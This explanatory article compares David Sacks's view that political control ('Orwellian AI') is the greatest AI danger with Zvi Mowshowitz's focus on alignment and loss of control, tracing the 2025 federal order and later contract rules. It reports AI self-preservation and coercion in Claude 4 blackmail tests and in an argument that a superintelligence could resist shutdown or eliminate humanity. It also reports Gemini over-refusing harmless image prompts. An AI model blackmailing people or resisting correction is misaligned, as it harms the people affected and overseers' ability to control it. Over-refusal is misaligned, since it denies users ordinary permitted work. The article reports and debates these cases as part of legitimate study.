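# Zvi Mowshowitz and David Sacks on whether "woke AI" is the main danger from AI

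## What "woke AI" means and how it entered federal policy

"Woke AI" is what critics call AI models whose answers lean towards progressive views, especially on race and gender. The phrase entered American policy in July 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, defended the policy because he considers political control the greatest danger from AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, objected that the administration was leaving out a larger danger, which is that humans could lose control of advanced AI.

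Sacks is a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive. Trump picked him for two posts in December 2024, according to McKenzie (2024) in *Tech VC to be Trump's PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto 'Czar'*. One was a new role as "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency policy, and the other was chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of advisers from outside the federal government. His time as czar ended in March 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, attributed this to the 130-day limit on his kind of appointment, though Sacks had not served those days consecutively. He stayed on as co-chair of the council with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser. Trump did not name the council's first 13 members until 25 March 2026, according to Taylor (2026) in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. Besides "woke AI", Sacks uses the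 broader term "Orwellian AI" for AI that lies, rewrites history and monitors people in the service of those in power.

Mowshowitz holds no government post. He writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter best known for its long weekly round-ups of AI news. He has a different set of worries, which involve alignment, loss of control and existential risk. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour that its developers intend. This is hard because developers train a language model on text and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns may only resemble what they wanted. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. People who connect the three are usually thinking of AGI, meaning AI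 that matches humans at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. They argue that a badly aligned superintelligence might be impossible to switch off, whereas a badly aligned chatbot is a nuisance.

### The Gemini images of February 2024

Both camps draw on the same episode. In early February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Within weeks users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Gizmodo (2024) described Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people, and on 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at the company, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

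Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because, Raghavan wrote, its users live all over the world and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably does not want players of only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group or to produce inaccurate history. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that some responses had "shown bias" and called this "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

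Google had reason to call the embarrassing result an accident, but Raghavan acknowledged that the company had deliberately tuned the model for diversity. The episode can therefore support worries about politics in AI, because Google chose that goal, as well as worries about alignment, because what the model did differed from what Google intended.

### Executive Order 14319

Trump signed the order on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) is the official text. "Woke" occurs in the title and nowhere else. The target in the body of the order is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the usual name for programmes meant to widen the representation of disadvantaged groups and improve their treatment. In AI, under Section 1, DEI includes:

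- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs
- incorporating concepts "like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism"
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

The item on concepts is the vaguest. Anyone can check whether a model has distorted a crime statistic, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has "incorporated" the idea of unconscious bias or only explained it to a user who asked.

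Section 1 then gives three examples without naming any company. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which matches the Gemini images. Another declined to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races. A third generated the claim that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Section 1 also calls DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI". It does not mention threats to humanity's survival, which is what Mowshowitz means by the phrase "existential threat".

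Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for his campaign against critical race theory, contributed to the definition. Sacks wrote on X that when colleagues asked him how to define "woke", he told them Rufo was the one person to call. Rufo replied that he had helped identify DEI ideologies in the written principles that govern how AI systems behave. Neither man said which words of the order were Rufo's.

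Section 3 directs agency heads to buy only language models built according to two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

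That last exception means a developer may sell a model with a political slant to the government if the slant is disclosed, at least under that sentence of the order. In Section 4 Trump told the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions given to it before a user types anything), specifications, evaluations or similar documents. He also told the office to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where practicable. The separate ban on manipulating answers to favor dogma has no such exception, and it is unclear from the order how the two rules fit together.

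The Gemini case fits awkwardly with the order it inspired. According to Google, nobody intended the false history, so the ban on intentional encoding may not apply to it, although the truth-seeking principle clearly would. The pictures also came from Imagen 2, an image model, while the mandatory part of the order covers only models that answer in natural language.

The order is narrow in other ways too. Its duties apply only to federal purchasing, and Section 1 acknowledges that the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work when private customers buy them. Trump asked for guidance that took account of technical limitations, avoided being too prescriptive and made exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Every new federal contract for a language model was to include the two principles. A vendor that broke them and did not fix the violation within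 a reasonable period would pay the cost of removing its model. Section 5 states that the order creates no right that a private party could enforce in court.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies that Sacks signed with Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, on the same day. Its section on free speech likewise recommends that the government contract only with developers of frontier language models whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The same section recommends removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also recommends that the Commerce Department test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

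### From the order to contract terms

The guidance came on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, repeated the two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted the change of tone. Vought's memo used "woke" only when citing the order's title and resembled the government's ordinary handling of high-risk contracts, whereas Sacks had described the order as aimed mainly at DEI.

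Vought set two levels of disclosure. For every language model, agencies must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and training done abroad. It can also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as prompt pairs, which compare answers to matching questions about opposing political sides. Finally, it can ask about any change the vendor made to comply with the rules of a government other than the federal one, including foreign governments and American states.

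The memo's requirements do not cover national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply them there where practicable. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also exempt, though they must be checked before use. Agencies are to draw on the guidance for image and voice tools where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the memo lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

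Agencies then wrote quite different terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on 8 May, has some of the strictest. By default, an AI system may not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias and check their compliance every year. If a contractor breaks the clause and doesn't fix the problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions of the system, record the failure in its performance history or end the contract. Management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, are exempt for now.

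The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, first took a strict approach and then backed away from it. Its draft clause from February, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored the reference to DEI and left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. Vendors disliked that draft, and some still objected after GSA revised it. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the major complaints from companies such as Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia about a revised draft that summer.

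GSA removed most of the language on neutrality from the final version, including most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. This is roughly the order's truth-seeking principle without the word "historical". The government may still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. If it ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for removal costs only up to 25% of the affected order.

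The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 (Covington, 2026). The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gave 6 November as the planned date for adding it to the agency's standing catalogue of contracts. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its own regulations, so a formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come. The order and Vought's memo, which rank above the clause, remain in place. A vendor may therefore have to provide neutrality by default for the Energy Department and make reasonable efforts at accuracy for GSA with the same model.

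It is unclear whether any agency has rejected a vendor under the order. Will's account of the final clause mentions no such case. The best-known break between the government and an AI company in this period began over a different issue, the limits that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, places on military use. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's first draft just after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Under that draft, a system "must not refuse" government requests because of its vendor's discretionary policies, a term that fits the dispute with Anthropic better than the campaign against woke AI.

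### State laws on algorithmic discrimination

Unlike purchasing rules, the administration's action against state law affects the private market. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, which is unequal treatment of protected groups by automated systems. The law imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that build or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring.

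In December 2025 Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14365. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), it directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how federal consumer law overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", with Colorado's law as the example. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued to block the Colorado law, and on 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state regulation of AI.

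The department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome between groups, which the department argued pushes them to take race and sex into account. It also exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. The exemption is easier to challenge, because it does treat one purpose for discriminating more leniently than others. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate made the broader claim that such laws "force AI models to produce false results". That is true only if the results were accurate before they were adjusted, and a lending model trained on skewed records may have been wrong about some groups from the start.

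Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026 without waiting for a ruling, and set a new compliance date of 1 January 2027 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) still named the old act when it proposed its policy statement that summer, as Sequeira (2026) also reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. In the commission's view, federal rules override a law of that kind wherever the two conflict.

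The proposal would also apply directly to AI companies. A company that distorts its system's outputs for an undisclosed ideological purpose could be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can pursue any business for deception, whether or not it sells to the government. The proposal goes well beyond the 2025 order, which was hesitant about intervening in private markets, although disclosure matters in both. The commission took comments until 31 July 2026.

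Colorado's attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October 2026 on detailed rules under the replacement law. Earlier that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was on hold and that xAI's suit was continuing.

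## Sacks's case that political control of AI is the greatest danger

Sacks gave the fullest account of his view on a podcast run by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in an episode that a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates to 3 November 2025. According to a transcript of a rerun, *Replay 2025* (2026), Sacks said that the term "woke AI" was "insufficient" and that it "somehow trivializes" the problem. He preferred "Orwellian AI", which he said "rewrites history in real time", and compared the problem to *1984* rather than *The Terminator*.

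Sacks then argued that an AI assistant will have complete information about its user, which makes it "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you". He called this "by far the biggest risk of AI". So "woke AI is the real danger" is shorthand for a wider claim that whoever holds power will use AI to decide what people learn and to watch what they do. Progressive bias is his main example, but the argument would apply to a government of any party.

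Sacks's argument has the advantage of not requiring a technical breakthrough. A popular chatbot can mislead its users or record what they ask without being smarter than they are, and Sacks expects AI to become "the main way that we interact and get our information online".

That is a plausible forecast. Marc Andreessen, one of the hosts, put the number of users at about 600 million, which shows that AI is popular but not that people depend on it for news. A month later, in Hugh Hewitt's radio interview *David Sacks, President Trump’s Czar On AI* (2025), Sacks said that a chatbot is "really like a better web search". He meant this as reassurance about science-fiction scenarios, but it also supports his own fear, since a small change to what a search engine shows can affect many people.

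### Discrimination laws and altered answers

Sacks's main example of political control of AI was the laws on algorithmic discrimination in Colorado, Illinois and California. As he described them, a developer is liable if its model's output has a "disparate impact", meaning that it leaves a protected group worse off, even unintentionally. Businesses that discriminate already break civil rights law, whatever tool they use. The new laws also hold the company that made the tool liable, though it cannot know every way customers will use it. An answer could be "100% true and accurate" and still contribute to a decision with a disparate impact. Sacks thought developers could comply only by building in a "DEI layer" that withholds or distorts risky answers.

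Sacks is right that companies tend to be cautious when they face liability for uses they can't foresee. But Colorado's original law was about decisions such as hiring, and it gave developers little reason to change a model's answer about history. Sacks didn't account for that limit when he guessed that a model would break the law if it "says something bad about illegal aliens". Colorado has since replaced the act, so his prediction about compliance may never be tested directly.

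Sacks also blamed the Gemini images on the Biden administration. He said its executive order on AI contained about 20 pages of DEI language. Google gave a commercial explanation. If that explanation is right, the episode is good evidence that a company can distort history through its own choices, but weaker evidence that a government made it do so.

### The social media precedent

Sacks relies on the Twitter Files as evidence of government involvement. These are internal documents that Elon Musk gave to journalists after he bought Twitter in 2022. Sacks said they showed "the deep state" working with social media companies on censorship. He expects the "trust and safety apparatus" of those companies, the teams and rules for deciding which posts to remove, to move over to AI. He had made the same point in an August 2025 post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)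 reprinted, and had called "a marriage of corporate and state power" the most likely dystopian outcome.

Officials pressed platforms to remove posts, but whether they coerced the companies is still disputed. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Murthy v. Missouri* in 2024, when it ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

Officials apply this kind of pressure through phone calls and private meetings, so any administration can use it without a law on AI. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) said that federal decisions about advanced models under Trump were made through "improvised channels", with implications for free expression. When Amazon had concerns, it took them to the Treasury secretary. The precedent therefore supports Sacks's fear of state pressure more than his belief that light regulation would prevent it.

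### Safety rules as a means of control

Sacks and Mowshowitz disagree most directly about safety regulation, which Sacks thinks would make political control easier. In the progression he described, states first require reports from AI companies, as California did in its law SB 53, and Washington then requires its permission before anyone releases a new model. Big companies with large government affairs teams get that permission and start-ups don't, so the market shrinks to a few firms that officials can pressure. Because AI affects every business and most information, the power to regulate it brings "a lot of control over lots of other things".

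Sacks describes the companies' role in this as regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to keep out rivals, and his main target is Anthropic. On the podcast he cited a lawyer who had heard Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, speak at a conference. According to Sacks, the lawyer said Clark had admitted that SB 53 was a stepping stone to pre-approval and that making people afraid was part of the strategy. Sacks called this a "smoking gun", but the account is second-hand, and Sacks himself said that Anthropic denied the charge.

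Andreessen added that Biden officials had told him they would ban open-source AI and pick two or three winners. His firm invests in new AI companies, so he had a financial stake in the policy. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised a similar question about the financial interests of Sacks, who came to the White House from the technology business.

The worry that regulation would favour large incumbents is reasonable, whoever voices it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. In August, Sacks complained that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) responded that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

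The step from capture to censorship is harder to defend, because a regulator can test whether a model helps people build weapons without examining its output on race or elections. Sacks's argument is stronger as a point about leverage, since an agency that can delay a release for months can extract favours on subjects outside its remit. Writing narrow criteria, firm deadlines and court review into the law would reduce that leverage.

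Sacks also said on the podcast that the left "needs a central organizing catastrophe" to justify controlling the economy and information, and that AI was replacing climate change in that role. In the same month, Fortune (2025) reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. He said it was funded by billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

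Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, replied in June 2026 that worry about AI is bipartisan. Sacks's own remarks support this. He complained on the podcast that "even Republican politicians" were falling for the story, and he acknowledged to Hewitt that many Republican governors objected to federal control of AI rules. Even if a fear is politically useful to someone, it can still be correct.

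### Competition and open models as the remedy

Sacks's remedy is to keep AI decentralized. In the August 2025 post he counted five major American companies competing at the frontier, with models of similar ability that kept overtaking one another. A government would find it harder to capture several strong companies than one. He also expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to play a large role. He estimated that they offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost. On the podcast he called open source "synonymous with freedom", because people who run a model on their own hardware keep control of their information.

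This is a serious answer to surveillance for those who use it. But most people don't run their own models, and Sacks has stressed that the best AI is in ordinary consumer products. Open models would therefore protect companies and enthusiasts long before they protected the general public. Sacks also acknowledged that the best open models at the time were Chinese, which is a problem if they are meant to counter state censorship. A user can retrain such a model to remove a slant, but has to notice it first.

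By Sacks's own account, competition has weakened. He warned in 2025 that the market might shrink to a monopoly or duopoly, and admitted that he didn't know what to do about it. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that AI was now a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. He had written in August 2025 that "winner-take-all dynamics are more likely to produce Orwellian outcomes", so if he is right about the duopoly, his reasoning implies that the danger has grown.

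### Why Sacks ranks loss of control lower

Sacks does not deny that AI could be dangerous in itself. In 2024 he called AGI "a potential successor species". He co-hosts the *All-In* podcast, and Mowshowitz's *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* credited the hosts with having "repeatedly agreed AI existential risk is real" in 2025. Sacks ranks this risk below political control mainly because he thought the evidence by then was going against it.

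Much of that evidence concerned "take-off", a scenario in which one model improves itself, pulls ahead of the rest and becomes a superintelligence. Sacks argued in August 2025 that if this were happening, companies could not keep leapfrogging each other. That was a fair point about the market at the time, but loss of control doesn't require a single winner. Several companies in a close race could each build a system they can't correct, and the race would give them less time to check it.

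He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them and verify the results. He told Hewitt that a Skynet-style machine revolt was "pretty much in the realm of science fiction". But an AI system that doesn't set its own goals can still pursue the ones it is given in ways its developers did not want, which is the usual worry about alignment. AI agents also need less constant human direction than they did in 2025, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

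The podcast's hosts asked Sacks about a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2028. Some people expect such systems to speed up progress until they produce AGI. Sacks thought this was backwards, because a researcher has to choose objectives and change course, so automating the job would require AGI first. He conceded that AI might do parts of the job better than people. Automating only those parts could still speed up research well before AGI exists.

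Finally, Sacks distrusts how people argue for the risk. He called a study in which a model blackmailed a researcher "contrived", arguing that it is easy to steer a model towards the answer you want. He also objected to the argument that even a 1% chance of extinction should outweigh everything else. Many people would share that objection, but it doesn't answer those who think the chance is much higher. Sacks limited several of these claims to the evidence "at this stage", and said he didn't know whether anyone could predict what would happen beyond five or ten years.

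### Sacks's position in 2026

Sacks restated the Orwellian argument in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies. ANI's *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026) quotes his reply that this would speed up a "corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". He wrote that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should worry even more about "Central Government AI", which "won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality". The concern is reasonable because half of a company's shares would normally bring a great deal of voting power, though Congress could create a stake without votes. Sacks also gave a new reason for public anxiety, which was that the heads of AI companies keep predicting massive job losses.

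The word "already" is striking from an adviser to the sitting president. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in the same month Sacks criticised a policy idea on his own side, warning against restricting access to the most advanced American models. He cited the AI race rather than censorship as his reason. He still used the older vocabulary, attacking "woke lobotomized models" in a July post.

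By September the argument had moved to whether AI companies should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei then called for the leading companies to slow down together, and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss safety. Sacks told them to go ahead without one. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wrote that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to create it. He accused them of wanting to form a cartel and of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, the rule that makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes his complaint that METR, a group that evaluates AI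 models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

Sacks told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Yet in the Bloomberg interview he called standards for transparency and auditing a good idea, as long as the auditors were truly independent. Two days later he said that no new regulation was needed, Rozen (2026) reported in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant voluntary standards.

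His preference for liability is at least consistent, because courts can punish a harmful product without giving an official power over a model's output. Liability suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage far beyond its assets and a lawsuit comes after the harm.

Sacks has changed his position on some points. He now describes the AI market as a duopoly, though he once saw healthy competition. He accepts that companies may slow down voluntarily, and he talks more about cartels than about DEI. He still thinks that the people who would control AI are a bigger threat than the technology, and he still opposes any system of government approval.

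Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei published a second set of proposals on 30 November. They call for five kinds of safety regulation for all frontier companies, including government power to block risky training. Sacks again called this regulatory capture. A year earlier he had predicted that Anthropic's support for transparency laws would lead to a request for government approval, and he was largely right. The proposals don't show whether Anthropic wants to hold back its rivals or is worried about the risks it describes, and a power to block risky training is still quite different from a power to decide what a chatbot tells people.

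## Mowshowitz's objection and what he conceded

Mowshowitz's case against Sacks has to be pieced together from several posts. It might be called the displacement objection, the claim that concern about political bias has taken attention away from catastrophic and loss-of-control risks. In June 2025 he was answering an episode of Sacks's podcast, in July reviewing the AI Action Plan, and in November answering Elon Musk. He seems not to have replied directly to Sacks's remarks that November about "Orwellian AI". Some of what he wrote also counts against the objection.

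### What the Action Plan leaves out

His July review, *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, went through the plan clause by clause. He noted that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence, "either by those or other names", and that it also omits existential risk and loss of control. The plan opens with a promise that winning the AI race will bring a golden age, and he objected to the certainty: "Not can. Will." At the end, he complained that the rhetoric left out "the most important concerns of all".

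Mowshowitz did not take the plan's omission of AGI as proof of indifference. AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution even if AGI never arrives, so a government can consistently write about AI's importance without mentioning AGI. He also thought the people who wrote the plan were preparing for AGI as best they could without saying so. This reading is generous and hard to check, because a programme to study the inner workings of AI models looks much the same whether the people behind it fear losing control or just want reliable products.

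Mowshowitz comes close to the displacement objection when he discusses the plan's proposal to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. He called the proposal great but wished the government would test how models are aligned in general, since propaganda is "only one of many things we should worry about". A political worry does seem to have narrowed this safety test, though elsewhere the plan calls for broader testing of foreign systems for security risks.

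However, Mowshowitz named other causes when he explained why the government neglected safety. Later in 2025, he wrote in *AI #132 Part 2* that he would love to see the government define a framework for responsible AI development, but he thought its priority was to prevent one, and otherwise to focus on "maximizing Nvidia's share price". Nvidia makes most advanced AI chips. If he is right, an administration with no interest in "woke AI" could have neglected loss of control just as much.

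### Safety advocates and diversity policy

The June post came out of a dispute over Congress's budget bill, which at that point included a ten-year ban on states enforcing almost any law on AI. Anthropic opposed the ban, and the news site Semafor reported that this had angered the administration. Sacks and his co-hosts on *All-In* then attacked the company. By Mowshowitz's account, they treated Anthropic, effective altruism, limits on chip exports, former Biden officials and diversity policy as parts of one project to control AI worldwide, and blamed that project for the Gemini images.

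Mowshowitz denied that any such project existed. He wrote that people who worry about AI killing everyone are at best indifferent to DEI, and that "Google was being stupid and woke all on its own". He accepted that some people, including some who had worked for Biden, would use AI policy to promote left-wing values, but said they were different people from those who worry about AI killing everyone.

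Mowshowitz worked from a transcript that mostly did not identify the speakers, so his post is better evidence of what people said on the show than of what Sacks said. But Sacks later made a similar charge, and 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him accusing Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI" through Democratic states like California.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the Gemini images. Google's own explanation supports him, and so does the timing, because Biden had signed his order on AI only about three months before the feature came out. Mowshowitz's assurance that Anthropic doesn't care about DEI is weaker, because he is a sympathetic observer. The company had hired three people from Biden's AI team, though it also employed policy staff with Republican ties. Biden's order covered both safety testing and civil rights, so an opponent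 of the order would understandably see the two as a single programme.

Mowshowitz also objected to how the hosts used "doomer", a dismissive name for people who fear disaster from AI. They applied it to anyone who warned of job losses, and he suspected that they sometimes meant job losses when they said "existential risk". The difference matters for policy because a government can wait to see whether unemployment rises and then respond, as he recommended, but nobody can respond after extinction. He thought this confusion was largely sincere, though he accused the hosts of bad faith elsewhere in the post. He offered to talk to them either way.

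### A "woke" superintelligence as one case of a general problem

Mowshowitz made his most philosophical argument in the first week of November 2025, against Musk. Musk had worried on Joe Rogan's podcast that an AI infected with the "woke mind virus" might set out to exterminate humanity. Mowshowitz thought Musk had noticed something important but failed to generalise it.

Suppose, for example, that a superintelligence's only goal is to prevent misgendering. It could make incidents rarer through education or censorship, but even at one incident a year for every thousand people, a population of eight billion would have eight million a year. If there were no people, there would never be another incident. An AI that cares only about the total would therefore prefer human extinction, even if it didn't hate humans.

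That calculation gives the same result if the goal is to prevent crime, pain or woke remarks, because all of them require people. It therefore doesn't depend on the goal being progressive. Mowshowitz argued that any superintelligence mainly concerned with preventing bad things has a reason to make sure no humans are left to cause them.

An AI with a positive goal, such as acquiring knowledge, needs a different reason to wipe out humanity, because people don't add to a count of bad things it is trying to reduce. But people use energy and materials that could go into computers and laboratories, and they might switch the AI off or change its goal. AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, including resources and their own survival. Mowshowitz concluded that unless developers hit "a very narrow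 target", the best strategy for a superintelligence is to wipe out humanity, gather more resources and pursue some bizarre version of its goal.

Musk's own solution is to build an AI that seeks the truth above all. Mowshowitz replied that humans would not survive that either. Musk later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see where humanity goes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, answered that the AI could find this out most easily if humanity went "nowhere". Musk also said that people are more interesting than rocks, but a maximiser would weigh people against everything else it could make with the same resources, not just against rocks.

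This argument doesn't count against the truth-seeking principle in the executive order, which calls for accurate answers, not a system that pursues truth at any cost.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a superintelligence would pursue one goal without limit. Current language models don't obviously work like that. They learn many habits and preferences in training, and these often limit one another. Someone who expects more powerful systems to work the same way can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

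Mowshowitz worries that good behaviour learned in familiar situations will not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In *AI #168* (May 2026), he discussed an Anthropic study of why its Claude 4 models would blackmail people in certain tests. Most of the company's alignment training had used ordinary chats, and the lessons had not carried over to situations where the model could use software tools. Anthropic cut the misbehaviour to 3% by rewriting its training examples so that the model also reasoned about its values. Mowshowitz praised the work but asked where else the training might be failing to generalise.

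The study is also relevant to Sacks's complaint that a blackmail experiment was "contrived". Mowshowitz accepted that the scenario was contrived but thought the test was useful because it gave Anthropic a specific problem to fix. He didn't mention Sacks in that discussion.

Musk imagined an AI acting on its own, whereas Sacks fears officials who use an obedient AI against citizens. Mowshowitz's argument about Musk's scenario therefore doesn't refute Sacks. One could extend it by pointing out that officials who gave a superintelligence a badly chosen goal would be in as much danger as everyone else, but that is an inference from what Mowshowitz wrote about Musk.

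### Why models lean to the centre-left

Mowshowitz also disagrees with Sacks about where political bias comes from. In the July review, Mowshowitz described almost every AI model as "center-left and modestly libertarian" in most situations, because developers train them all on "the same internet and base reality". He suspected that the White House had not thought through the order's neutrality principle, since models lean this way "without a finger on the scale" and a developer would have to interfere to make one more conservative.

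He added in November that it is very hard to move models away from this position "without also causing havoc", citing the "MechaHitler" episode involving Musk's chatbot Grok. In May 2026 he wrote that capable models converge on a similar cluster of beliefs. He was responding to roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who had complained that even Grok and the Chinese models shared the same outlook. Mowshowitz remarked that attempts to make an AI either "not woke" or woke had gone badly.

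Mowshowitz doesn't distinguish between two causes of models' left lean. If the facts support left-leaning views, correcting the models would make them less accurate, but if the lean comes from who writes on the internet, a careful correction might make them more accurate. He warned that models are "wrong about plenty of things", so he wasn't treating their shared opinions as proof. He said little about the later stages of training, in which companies reward some answers over others. Google's tuning of Gemini shows that a company can add its own bias to any already in the data.

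### The safety provisions he praised

Despite the omissions, Mowshowitz called the Action Plan "net helpful" and far better than he had expected. He had been very worried that it would do more harm than good. He thanked the people who wrote it, including Dean Ball, then a White House adviser. Several of the provisions he liked deal with the dangers he cares about:

- **Interpretability and control.** The plan proposes a programme to develop ways of understanding AI models, controlling them and making them harder to trick. He was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all".
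- **Evaluation.** The government would support better methods for testing models and check frontier systems for national security risks. He called the security tests excellent, but he wanted to know how officials would get to run them before a model's release and what they would do if they found something.
- **Biosecurity.** Laboratories with federal funding would have to use DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and suppliers would share data about suspicious ones. He considered biological weapons the biggest practical danger in the near term. Asked by himself whether the measures were sufficient, he answered "Oh, hell no", but he thought they would help a great deal.
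- **Chip exports.** He welcomed the proposals to verify where advanced chips end up and to enforce export controls more strictly.

Mowshowitz's general reason for being so positive was that, as he wrote, the sensible precautions are much the same whether one thinks humanity has a 90% or a 10% chance of surviving the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, at least while governments do so little. Nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on, so even an administration that cares only about winning the race should fund alignment and testing. That makes it possible to work with officials who never mention extinction.

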